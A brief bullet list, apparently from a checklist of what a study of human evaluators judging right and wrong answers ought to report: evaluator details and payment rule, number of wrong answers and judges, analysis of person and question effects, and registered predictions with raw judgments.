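- Who the evaluators were, what they could consult, how long they had, and the exact payment rule.
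- How many different wrong answers the study used, how many people judged each one, and how the analysis allowed for differences between people and between questions.
- Every registered prediction and its result, with the individual judgments available for reanalysis.
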